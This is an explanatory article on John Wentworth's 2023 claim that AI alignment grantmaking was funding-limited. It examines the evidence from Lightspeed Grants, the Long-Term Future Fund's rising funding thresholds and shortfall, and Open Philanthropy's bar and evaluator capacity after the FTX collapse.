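# John Wentworth's "Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now" (2023) and AI safety funding after FTX

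## What Wentworth claimed, and the funding field he described

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the early 2020s, much of the alignment work outside AI companies depended on donations. In July 2023, John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that the grantmakers who distribute those donations had run short of money. For years before that, they had told him they could fund every person and project they found promising and still have money left. Wentworth was an independent alignment researcher, not a grantmaker, and was working at the time on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, mostly on AI risk. In the post, a few paragraphs on the forum LessWrong, he passed on what grantmakers had told him in casual conversation.

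A grantmaker's funding bar is the lowest project quality it will fund. A grantmaker is funding-limited when it can't afford every project above its bar, and talent-limited when it has money left after funding them all. An extra donation to a funding-limited grantmaker pays for the best project it would otherwise have turned away, while a donation to a talent-limited one goes unspent or funds a project the grantmaker thought too weak.

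### A field with few donors

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest funder. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. One commenter under Wentworth's post put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022 at more than $70 million, compared with about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The LTFF was only partly a separate source, since it reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also made grants. In mid-2023, Oliver Habryka's team ran Lightspeed Grants, a fast funding round with about $5 million to give.

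Most of this money came from effective altruism, a small movement whose members try to put their donations and careers where they will do the most good. Its longtermist wing prioritizes the far future, and therefore preventing anything that might end human history early, including AI. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed roughly $46 billion to the movement's causes. Todd attributed $22.5 billion of this to Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy and $16.5 billion to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Together, these two groups accounted for about 85% of the total. Todd called the figures very rough and warned that the value of FTX "could easily fall 80%" in a market crash.

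Todd's name for the situation was a funding overhang: committed money was growing faster than the number of people able to use it. By Todd's estimate the money had grown about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of committed members had lately grown by 10–20% a year. An example with partly invented numbers shows how the overhang works. Suppose that an endowment yields 2% a year for ever, that donors employ 30% of the movement's members, and that each costs $100,000 a year. Then

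overhang per year = 0.02 × committed money − 0.30 × members × $100,000.

With $10 billion and 2,500 people, as in 2015, the endowment yields $200 million and salaries take $75 million, leaving a surplus of $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people, as in 2021, the surplus is $775 million. The practical conclusion was that the movement was short of people who could run big projects, evaluate grants, or think of good ways to spend large sums.

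The formula measures donors' wealth, but applicants depend on how much donors choose to give in a particular year. In early 2020, Todd had estimated annual giving at about $420 million for the whole movement, including global health, or around 1% of the committed capital. Even without the FTX founders' $16.5 billion, the 2021 example still has a surplus of $445 million a year. A grantmaker can therefore face the kind of shortage Wentworth reported while the field's donors remain very rich and the overhang, as Todd measured it, persists. *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the term altogether. It argued that extra money had always been useful and that funding had never been easy to get. The bar for funding had changed, according to the post, but a change by a factor of two would alter few decisions, whereas a factor of five or ten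 might alter more.

Grantmakers did talk at the time much as Wentworth remembered. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Caleb Parikh, the executive director of EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, said funders could already fund so many projects that many of those they rejected looked harmful to them or had little upside. A commenter in *How to prevent that projects with large downside risk get funded?* had heard several times from big funders that everything in AI safety that should get money was getting it. Nonlinear, which was setting up a network to put applications before many funders at once, disagreed with Parikh and pointed to people who had received only part of the money they needed. Parikh had asked for good projects that got no funding, and a count of those would leave out the partly funded ones.

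### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said he had gone into finance to "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The FTX Future Fund, which made grants for the long-term future, opened in late February 2022. Kahn (2022) reported in the Fortune article *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

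The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. AI accounted for 76 of them and $20 million, a modest share of the fund's spending but four times what the LTFF spent on AI safety in the whole of 2022. Most of the AI grants, 60 of the 76, came through regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Bringing in new people was one of the stated aims, and many of these grants were small and went to newcomers. More than 20 paid promising university students $3,000 to $20,000 for a summer of research and study, mainly in AI safety. Another grant, of up to $490,000, paid for a nine-week course in machine learning and its safety problems for up to 100 students.

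By 1 September the fund's commitments had reached $160 million, but some of that money had not yet been paid out, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). The $190 million that Gamboa (2022) reported for the Associated Press included the wider FTX Foundation and related nonprofits. Observers had expected the Future Fund to supply as much as 40% of all longtermist grants from effective altruism in 2022, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

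The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

Grantees who had already been paid had a different worry, clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate reclaims payments the company made before it failed. In the United States, the estate can most readily pursue payments from the 90 days before the filing. It can go back two years if it argues that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach, and two years covered the Future Fund's whole existence. Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* reported that FTX's new management had asked recipients to return its contributions and said it would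 otherwise sue for the money with interest. The Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, was among those that did not wait for a lawsuit. It said in a statement copied by the Longterm Wiki that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return it. The time limit for most such claims eventually expired, as the title of *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* states, but in 2023 a cautious organisation had reason to leave FTX money unspent.

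Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants, and the LTFF raised its own bar at the end of 2022.

### The post, claim by claim

Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had previously had money left over, and their hard problem was turning it into promising researchers. The usual attempts were finding new places to recruit and designing training programmes. "Within the past month or two," he wrote, "that situation has reversed." The post was up by 20 July 2023, when a commenter quoted that day's bank interest rates, so he was placing the reversal around May to July.

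Wentworth's evidence was that he had heard Lightspeed Grants had received far more applications above "the bar for basic promising-ness" than it could fund, and that the LTFF did not have enough money for all the grants it wanted to make. He described this as mostly word of mouth and asked anyone who knew more to speak up.

This is thin evidence for a claim about a whole field. Both funders were small, with around $5 million each to give, and neither report concerned Open Philanthropy, which spent about fourteen times as much on AI safety as the LTFF did. The wording about Lightspeed is also loose, because basic promise is a low bar and a funder willing to pay for anything that clears it will nearly always be short of money. Wentworth does not address whether Lightspeed was turning away projects that would have found a funder in 2021 or 2022, which we would need to know to tell whether the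 field had changed.

Wentworth did not know whether the funding shortage would last. He wrote that alignment research had gone mainstream, which should bring in both researchers and funders. The researchers might have arrived first, in which case more funding would follow, or the shortage might be "the new normal".

He drew four lessons from it. The first was that wealthy people who had held back because the field did not seem to need their money should now give.

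Wentworth's second point was that earning to give might be useful again for alignment if the shortage persisted, but that committing to it in mid-2023 meant betting that it would. A commenter thought this too strict, since someone with a high income could invest while money was plentiful and donate in the next shortage, and so would only be betting that another shortage would come. Another commenter quoted Todd's 2021 article, in which Todd thought a donor would typically have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million, to be worth as much as a research lead, an entrepreneur or a grantmaker who suited the job well. A commenter from the alignment organisation FAR would still rather hire someone above its hiring bar than have that person earn and donate, but said the comparison was getting a lot closer, and that people with high earning potential and a poor fit for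 AI safety work might well do more good by giving.

Third, Wentworth expected grants for upskilling, training junior people and recruitment to make much less sense to grantmakers. Such grants produce future applicants, which is useful when a fund has money to spare, but a fund already turning good applicants away would mostly be adding to the number it can't support. Finally, he suggested that applicants might now do better by asking for less. Grantmakers had consistently told him that most people asked for too little. He was unsure whether that would change, but thought a change was more likely now than usual.

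Wentworth did not recommend government funding, and when a commenter raised it, he answered that he would prefer no funding to public funding. He argued that politicians cannot judge alignment research, so they would defer to whoever passed for an expert, and a large influx of money would fill the field with people who did useless work but then set its standards. Cancer research survives a similar problem because clinical trials eventually show what works, but alignment has no comparable test. His opponent in the thread replied that private funders also rely on superficial markers, and that France, which has many secure, publicly funded posts, had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. Another commenter thought mathematics was a poor comparison because a reader can check a proof. The exchange shows that Wentworth wanted more money for alignment only from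 people who understood the problem.

### Where FTX comes in

The post never mentions FTX and hints at only one cause, that alignment had become mainstream. A commenter made the link to FTX's collapse and thought the field had been short of money ever since November 2022. In the commenter's account, FTX had a great deal of money and a low bar for funding, so more projects started and more people felt encouraged to join, on top of the field's ordinary growth. After the collapse, promised grants never arrived, some organisations were afraid to spend the money they had, and other funders replaced only part of what was lost. Some months later several grant rounds opened, and applicants, including people FTX's money had drawn in, overwhelmed each of them. (The comment lists FTX itself among those rounds, probably a slip for Lightspeed.)

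The Future Fund's records support part of this. The fund did set out to bring in newcomers, and its many small grants to students and career changers could be expected to produce new applicants a year later. The claim that the bar was low is more doubtful, since the fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications and funded 69, about 4%. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already working in the fund's areas or involved in effective altruism. If FTX lowered the bar for AI work, it was probably through the regrantors.

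The commenter also dates the shortage half a year earlier than Wentworth does. The LTFF's higher bar for grants at the end of 2022 supports the earlier date. A shortage can go unnoticed until a funder opens a round and counts the applications, so Wentworth may have dated it from when he learned of it.

Factors other than FTX also pushed in this direction. Other commenters had left Waymo and Amazon after layoffs there and moved towards AI safety, and one of them also cited the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. By August 2022, three months before FTX failed, falling share and crypto prices had halved the movement's committed capital, according to an update by Todd that another commenter cited. The same commenter estimated that AI safety funding had been roughly flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year. At those rates, funding per researcher falls by about 40%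 in two years, even if no donor leaves.

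## The evidence that good projects went unfunded for lack of money

*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* gave no numbers for Lightspeed Grants, but an applicant soon posted some in the comments, taken from their rejection email. About 600 applicants had asked for roughly $150 million by default and $350 million at most, against a budget of $5 million. The applicant concluded that Lightspeed could fund only about 3% of applications, but 3% is the share of the money requested, and a funder that favours small requests can help a larger share of applicants.

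### Lightspeed's applications and its results

The $150 million is a poor measure of the shortage because asking for money took little effort. Lightspeed Grants told applicants that the form should take one to two hours and that they could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million. The average default request was $250,000, about seven times the LTFF's average grant. Habryka also told organisations it was worth applying to both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding up requests across funders would count some projects twice.

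Another commenter under Wentworth's post used Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, to estimate how much of the $150 million would have been well spent. The result was $2–3 million of high-quality requests, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. That range is wide enough to fit almost any view of whether good projects lacked money. If the central estimate is right, Lightspeed's $5 million was more than enough to cover every good project, and the round is evidence against Wentworth's claim, but if the top of the range is right, $20 million of good projects went unfunded.

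The round's organiser, evidently Habryka, had evaluated the applications and gave a better estimate in August 2023. Commenting on *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a LessWrong post asking funders to publish short, regular updates on their finances, he said he had found $15–20 million of grants that he would have made at the bar he had used in the past for the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He guessed that he could have found another $5–10 million with more time. He expected to distribute between $5 million and $10 million.

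By this estimate, only 10–13% of the money requested was for projects Habryka would have funded, but that was still three or four times the announced budget. The estimate also provides a comparison with earlier years, which Wentworth's post lacked, because Habryka applied his old standard to new applications. However, it is one person's judgement, and he was looking for more donors to Lightspeed at the time.

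Lightspeed ended up with more money than it had announced. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) put Lightspeed's recommended grants at $9.62 million. It published Lightspeed's results alongside its own because Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The list has more than 90 recipients, roughly 15% of the number of applications. Lightspeed paid in two tranches, and the first-tranche grants add up to about $5.7 million. More money then came in, and the organisers reversed some of their rejections. More than 20 recipients are listed with a grant only in the second tranche, including an $86,000 grant for a project on interpretability (working out what goes on inside AI models).

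This is about as close as the episode comes to an experiment. A funder that had turned people away received roughly $4 million more and spent it on applicants it already had, without needing to recruit others. The evaluators may have lowered their standards as they went down the list, but $9.62 million is still well short of the $15–20 million that Habryka thought cleared his usual bar.

Alignment work accounted for only part of Habryka's $15–20 million in unmet demand, since Lightspeed invited any project that might substantially improve humanity's future. Its grants included $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition, though most of the recipients whose names reveal their subject work on AI.

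Manifund, a regranting platform, also replied to the request for figures. It had received 60 funding requests in the previous month and had committed $670,000 of its initial $1.9 million. Its staff guessed that they could productively distribute another $1 million immediately and $10 million by the end of the year. Manifund had not yet committed about two-thirds of its money, so the guess was a forecast of what its regrantors would find with more money. That is weaker evidence than a list of projects that a funder has already evaluated and rejected.

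### The LTFF's scores and its rising bar

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), by the fund manager Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explains how the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decides which applications to fund. One fund manager, called the principal investigator, weighs each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average score is above a threshold.

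The funding threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9. Suppose three managers scored an application 3.5, 3 and 2, for an average of 2.83. The fund would have paid for the project in June 2023 but rejected it in August, even if no manager's opinion of it had changed.

To find out what each threshold cost, Parikh ranked the previous six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top down. He and Linch then drew some at random from each budget level, and Linch combined them into fictional but representative grants. The table shows some of the grants each budget increase would have added.

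| Money over six months | Threshold | Fictional grants added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
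| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series about the importance of this century ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to switch to the theory of agents, after an earlier training grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below any past bar | Travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that the managers do not think particularly important ($2,000) |

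The threshold of 2.9 lay between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so the fund was losing part of the $5 million row and everything below it. The losses in that row look serious because the field had spent years trying to recruit people like the promising graduate with a senior collaborator. The case for more money weakens quickly further down. Denying a second grant to someone whose first produced little, for example, seems a minor loss.

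The ranking is rough because fund managers score carefully only when an application is near the current threshold. For the others, they only need to know whether the application falls above or below it. The number of people who scored each application is also less clear than the procedure suggests. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Linch said it was usually two or three, but Habryka said one manager was evaluating the vast majority of grants, with a quick check by the fund's chair.

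The thresholds also show that "funding-limited" means little unless the bar is specified. With $5 million for the same applications, the fund would be $2.5 million short at a threshold of 2.0, could pay for every project that met a threshold of 2.5, and would have money left over at 2.9. A fund can always end a shortage by raising its bar, so donors have to ask whether the projects just below the bar are better than whatever else their money would buy. Linch and Parikh told donors who preferred another organisation's next project to give there instead.

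By that test, the LTFF had a good case in mid-2023. Linch said in September that the fund had tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022, but that a lack of cash had raised its bar since about June. He therefore expected its marginal grants to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's, and he thought a typical Open Philanthropy grantmaker would probably agree. If he was right, the LTFF was turning down projects better than some the field's largest funder was supporting.

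The fund first raised its bar eight months before Wentworth's post. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attributed this to a fall in the money available for longtermist projects generally. Their report for the fund, titled *April 2023*, covers its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund would have refused 28% of the grants it made in that period if it had applied the new bar earlier in 2022. It raised the bar again in July 2023 because it was worried about its own cash. Wentworth's "past month or two" fits the second increase well but doesn't cover the first.

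Outsiders could easily have missed the funding shortage too. The LessWrong user who posted the request for updates reports spending about six months asking people whether to do alignment research or earn to give, and says none of them mentioned that the field was short of money. The user started a project because they overestimated their chance of getting a grant, and the grant fell through.

Demand had meanwhile grown so much that even a fund with a steady income would have been short of money. In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34 of them for about $1.3 million, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its departing chair, Asya Bergal. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for $9.1 million. The average number of applications per month rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, and Linch and Parikh thought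 their quality had improved as well. Before November 2022 the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because too few applications cleared the old bar of 2.0. By 2023 enough applications cleared it to use up the whole $7.5 million.

Early-career applicants were among the first to lose out. Linch described a common borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who shows interest and above-average ability but nothing exceptional, and who wants six to twelve months to try a research project or to read and plan a career change. The typical application like this scored just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so it would have succeeded until November 2022 but failed afterwards. Wentworth expected this to happen to grants for training junior people.

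### The shortfall of August 2023

At the end of August, Linch (2023) set out the fund's finances in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal for donations to the LTFF and a sister fund. The LTFF wanted to give out $1 million a month for six months and to pay $200,000 towards running costs. Parikh expected individuals to donate about $700,000 in that time, going by past trends. Open Philanthropy, which wanted the fund to depend on it less, had replaced its usual grant with a promise to add $2 for every $1 from other donors. So

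money wanted = 6 × $1 million + $0.2 million = $6.2 million

money expected = $0.7 million × 3 = $2.1 million

shortfall = $6.2 million − $2.1 million = $4.1 million.

On these figures the fund could expect about a third of what it wanted. It asked donors for another $2 million because Open Philanthropy, whose match tripled the value of each donation, had capped its contribution at $3.5 million. The expected donations would use up $1.4 million of that, leaving $2.1 million to match the next $1.05 million. Those donations and their match would bring in $3.15 million, and donors would have to give the remaining $0.95 million without matching. If there had been no cap, another $1.4 million from donors would have closed the gap. An earlier announcement by EA Funds had put the gap at $3.84 million and the extra donations needed at $1.27 million. The second figure is too low because it doesn't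 account for the cap.

The least certain figure is the $1 million a month, the fund's estimate of the cost of funding everything above the 2.5 threshold. The fund had spent at about that rate from March to May 2023. But in a post earlier in August, Linch and Parikh had estimated the cost for the same threshold at roughly $5 million over six months, which would make the shortfall $3.1 million. The fund was short under either estimate, and on 3 July it had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending.

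The matched totals also overstate how much the field gained. Open Philanthropy said it would probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grantmaking. Two of every three dollars that reached the LTFF through the match therefore probably came from elsewhere in the same field, and a donor who thought Open Philanthropy's other grants were just as good had no reason to count them as a gain.

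Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF had already put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar until it knew how much it would raise. I think this is the strongest evidence from the LTFF, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the fund would have done with more money.

The managers had approved these projects by their usual standard but didn't fund them because they lacked the money. Bergal expected to make several of the grants after the fundraising, and donors covered part of the gap within weeks.

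In September Linch explained that the fund was holding such applications while it waited for donations and tried to interest other grantmakers in them, and that both took time. The delay left some applicants unsure of the status of their applications. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, one person who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised for missing the emails.

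Two fund managers gave their impressions in the August appeal. Habryka called the next $1.3 million, which would take about $430,000 from donors before matching, "among the best historical grant opportunities" of his time as a grantmaker. Many of the applications came from people who had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and wanted to continue the research they had begun there. Habryka thought these applications were urgent and better than usual. Lawrence Chan, who had recently joined the fund, had evaluated a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. He thought the fund could use another $2–3 million.

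Both men were helping to raise money, and fundraisers are unlikely to volunteer doubts about whether donations are needed. Habryka nevertheless said he had reservations about the LTFF and was unsure of the value of giving it more than about $2 million, half the official shortfall. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, said in the September session that she had not looked closely at the highest-rated applications and neither endorsed nor disputed his judgement of them.

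Chan was asking for enough money for the LTFF to keep accepting applications at about its usual rate. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund accepted 37% of all applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation.

By November 2023 the fund had a clearer idea of its income, and Linch and Parikh published ten more fictionalised applications, each based on one to three real ones that the fund had narrowly rejected in the previous three months. One applicant, a software engineer with seven years' experience at well-known companies, wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into technical AI safety. Another wanted $100,000 to finish a PhD on how an AI system can learn the wrong goals when it has information about only part of a situation. A British policy researcher with informal job offers from the US government needed $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer. A reader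 suggested also publishing applications that had narrowly succeeded, to avoid discouraging people. The reply was that those looked much the same, because quality did not drop sharply at the funding cutoff.

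## The view that evaluators and one large donor were the real limit

The LTFF ran out of money while Open Philanthropy, which had far more, did not step in. A commenter under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* offered one explanation. The commenter had asked Open Philanthropy staff at an effective altruism conference what the bottleneck was, and the staff said they had too few qualified AI safety grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. If so, what the field lacked was people able to judge who should get the money.

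### Too few people to judge applications

In the LTFF's September question session, hosted by Linch Zhang, someone asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for the excellent projects the fund said it couldn't afford. Bergal, who worked for both organizations, replied that Ajeya Cotra was then the only person working full-time on Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open application for these grants, and Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. She warned against concluding that a project was poor value because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

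Cotra explained in *New roles on my team* (2023) why only one person was left doing the job. Holden Karnofsky had left grantmaking for other work, and Bergal had moved full-time to another team. Cotra took over in autumn 2022, just before FTX failed, and then spent her time until about January on emergency grants to people the FTX Future Fund had left without money. The collapse therefore removed a donor and took up evaluators' time. Cotra had since hired one person and was advertising for more.

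Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy could take on the LTFF's applicants even if it wanted to. He guessed that its longtermist community-building team made 350–450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or roughly 45–65 grants each. The LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, or nearly 170 per full-time position. If the LTFF's applicants all went to Open Philanthropy, he expected most of them to wait months for an answer or be told to try the LTFF. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but couldn't afford.

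Signs of the same problem appeared outside the two funders. One commenter under Wentworth's post had heard that rich people were approaching AI safety professors who had no good way to spend the money. Nonlinear received about 500 applications in its first round, mostly from people who had not applied to funders like the LTFF. In the September session, a participant asked the LTFF to publish its waiting list with scores so that donors could fund projects directly. The participant said that Manifund and Nonlinear had already collected applications, but that evaluating them was still hard.

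In a hiring announcement that September, Open Philanthropy said its teams working on catastrophic risks "feel pinched and really need more capacity". It also thought that grantmaking on those teams had probably had a higher financial return than most earning to give for the same causes, because a few people there gave out tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Open Philanthropy had a reason to say this because it was recruiting, but the claim still counts against Wentworth's suggestion that earning to give might be useful again.

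### Large grants and small ones

Stephen McAleese, who had compiled figures on AI safety funding, argued in the thread that evaluation was the tighter limit, citing the grants made in 2022.

| AI safety grants in 2022 | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | About $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

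Open Philanthropy's much larger total came from fewer than half as many grants. McAleese reasoned that a grant takes a similar amount of administrative work whatever its size, and that a well-known organisation is easier to trust than a stranger. An organisation might therefore find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. He concluded that individuals and small projects were more short of money than organisations.

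The figures are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because they leave out the applications each funder rejected and the hours it spent on them. Organisations were also complaining about a lack of funding. In the same thread, the commenter from FAR said it could definitely use more, and someone else said the same of the Center for AI Safety.

Another commenter thought the real divide was between applicants the grantmakers knew and those they didn't, and McAleese agreed that this was a better description. A third commenter objected that a group usually needs money before it can become an organisation. On that view, a shortage of small grants in 2023 would leave Open Philanthropy with fewer organisations to fund later.

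### Why Open Philanthropy raised its bar

The main reply to the view that evaluators were the limit was that Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar after FTX collapsed. A commenter pointed out that funders do this when money is the limit. A funder short only of staff could keep its old bar and work through applications slowly.

Open Philanthropy's own explanation was mostly about money. It cited the loss of other funding, a fall in Meta's share price, and growth in the number of people and projects seeking support. It paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022 while it worked out a new bar for grants. To set the bar, it ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders, and sorted them into tiers.

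Grants in the top four tiers, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending in that period, would still have qualified under the new standard. The fifth tier, about another 30%, would have qualified only under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy's best guess was that 55% of the spending would have qualified.

This looks like a shortage of money, but the budget depended on how long Open Philanthropy wanted its money to last. If an endowment earns a real return *r* and the donor wants to use it up in *n* years, the donor can spend a constant amount each year, equal to this share of the initial sum:

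share = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a 5% return, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting assets each year if the money is to last 20 years, or 5.5% if it is to last 50. Open Philanthropy used that range of years to set its budget, and found that it could roughly double its longtermist spending before the money was on course to run out in about 20 years. Moskovitz wrote in early 2023 that "we weren't at full theoretical budget last year anyway" and that he thought they were underfunding work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million in 2023.

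Open Philanthropy could have funded more projects in 2023. It raised its bar for grants because it expected the number of good projects to keep growing and wanted to have money left for them. For a rejected applicant, this was little different from a shortage of money, and a new donor could still do good by funding projects that fell below the bar.

Staff time also affected the bar. Among other conditions, a fifth-tier grant could not take too long to investigate, so with more evaluators Open Philanthropy could have made more of these grants from the same endowment. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reports that, according to Open Philanthropy, its catastrophic-risk spending had previously been limited mainly by a lack of good opportunities, which matches what Wentworth remembered hearing from grantmakers.

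### A match in place of a grant

McAleese suggested that the LTFF could ask Open Philanthropy for more money, but at the time the two were trying to become more independent of each other. The commenter from FAR thought Open Philanthropy handled its power over grantees carefully, for example by giving a final grant to organisations it stopped supporting, but still called the field's dependence on it unhealthy. New funders would bring more evaluators as well as more money.

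The two organisations overlapped a good deal. The chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, both worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel. Zabel also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh. Parikh said that after the FTX Future Fund closed, he and Open Philanthropy became keener on a visibly independent grantmaker. He hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Another motive, according to the August appeal for donations, was that Open Philanthropy wanted to limit the damage to its reputation if something went wrong at EA Funds.

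They agreed that the chairs would step down and that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants to both funds with the 2:1 match for six months. Under the old arrangement, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra dollar from the public by giving a dollar less, so the public's dollar would in effect pay for something else in Open Philanthropy's portfolio. Zabel wanted the match to add weight to the judgement of outsiders who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting. It would also give the funds time to find other donors. Open Philanthropy excluded very large donors from the match so that the funds would not come to depend on another major backer.

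The LTFF's shortfall was therefore partly a choice. The $4.1 million it lacked was less than 1% of the roughly $700 million that Open Philanthropy planned to give that year. But the change from a grant to a match probably cost the LTFF little by itself. According to the appeal, the fund took in $7.4 million in 2022, 40% of it from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's share was about $1.5 million every six months, and the expected match was $1.4 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund stood to lose much more. Open Philanthropy had supplied 84% of its $10 million, or $4.2 million every six months, and the expected match was only $0.8 million.

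On a rough estimate from the same figures, the LTFF would have been $2.5 million short even if no donor had cut back, because income at the 2022 rate would have given it $3.7 million for six months and it wanted $6.2 million. Most of the remaining $1.6 million of the shortfall came from a fall in giving by donors other than Open Philanthropy. Parikh and Linch blamed that fall on the FTX crash, which had also left other organisations appealing to the same donors, and on a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency.

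The larger part, $2.5 million, reflects how much the fund's ambitions had grown. Habryka said its grant volume had risen about fivefold in one to two years, though the fund's application counts suggest the increase took longer.

One commenter suspected that the LTFF might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's recently raised bar, and that the match was a polite way to withdraw its support. Parikh pointed to Open Philanthropy's past grants, and to the match itself, as signs that it valued the fund. Zabel said the funds had reasonable processes and had supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy hadn't come across, but that nobody should necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement. She also wanted to save money for the projects Open Philanthropy thought best. Independence was clearly a motive, but these remarks don't rule out that Open Philanthropy also had a lower opinion of the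 LTFF.

### Whether the LTFF deserved the money

Some critics thought the LTFF was too badly run to be the independent funder the field needed. Nearly all its managers worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because some applicants waited far longer.

In the September session, Ryan Carey called the fund's malfunctioning "severe". The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, but Carey understood that applicants could wait weeks longer and have to send several emails to find out what was happening. He thought that if the fund couldn't manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

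Linch thought this complaint was fair, and said Manifund was faster. Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and pointed out that in 16 months his mostly part-time team had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended over 300 grants. Someone with experience of ordinary charity fundraising guessed that most foundations take three to six months. Carey replied that the LTFF was missing its own deadline. When Habryka blamed the rise in volume, another participant answered that a fund should be able to adapt in eight months to two years.

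Lack of money caused some of the delay. Some applications were on hold, and a higher bar for funding meant that managers had to choose between stronger projects, which took more thought. But Bergal thought the underlying problem was the fund's structure, because its managers were fitting the work around other jobs and nobody was formally managing them. She had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in good projects but gave everyone many more deadlines to track.

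Hiring grantmakers was difficult. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should take on grantmaking as well, and when the fund hired people she considered weaker, she had to spend more time checking their work. In September she said that if the fund could not find full-time staff within a few months, it should go back to fixed rounds.

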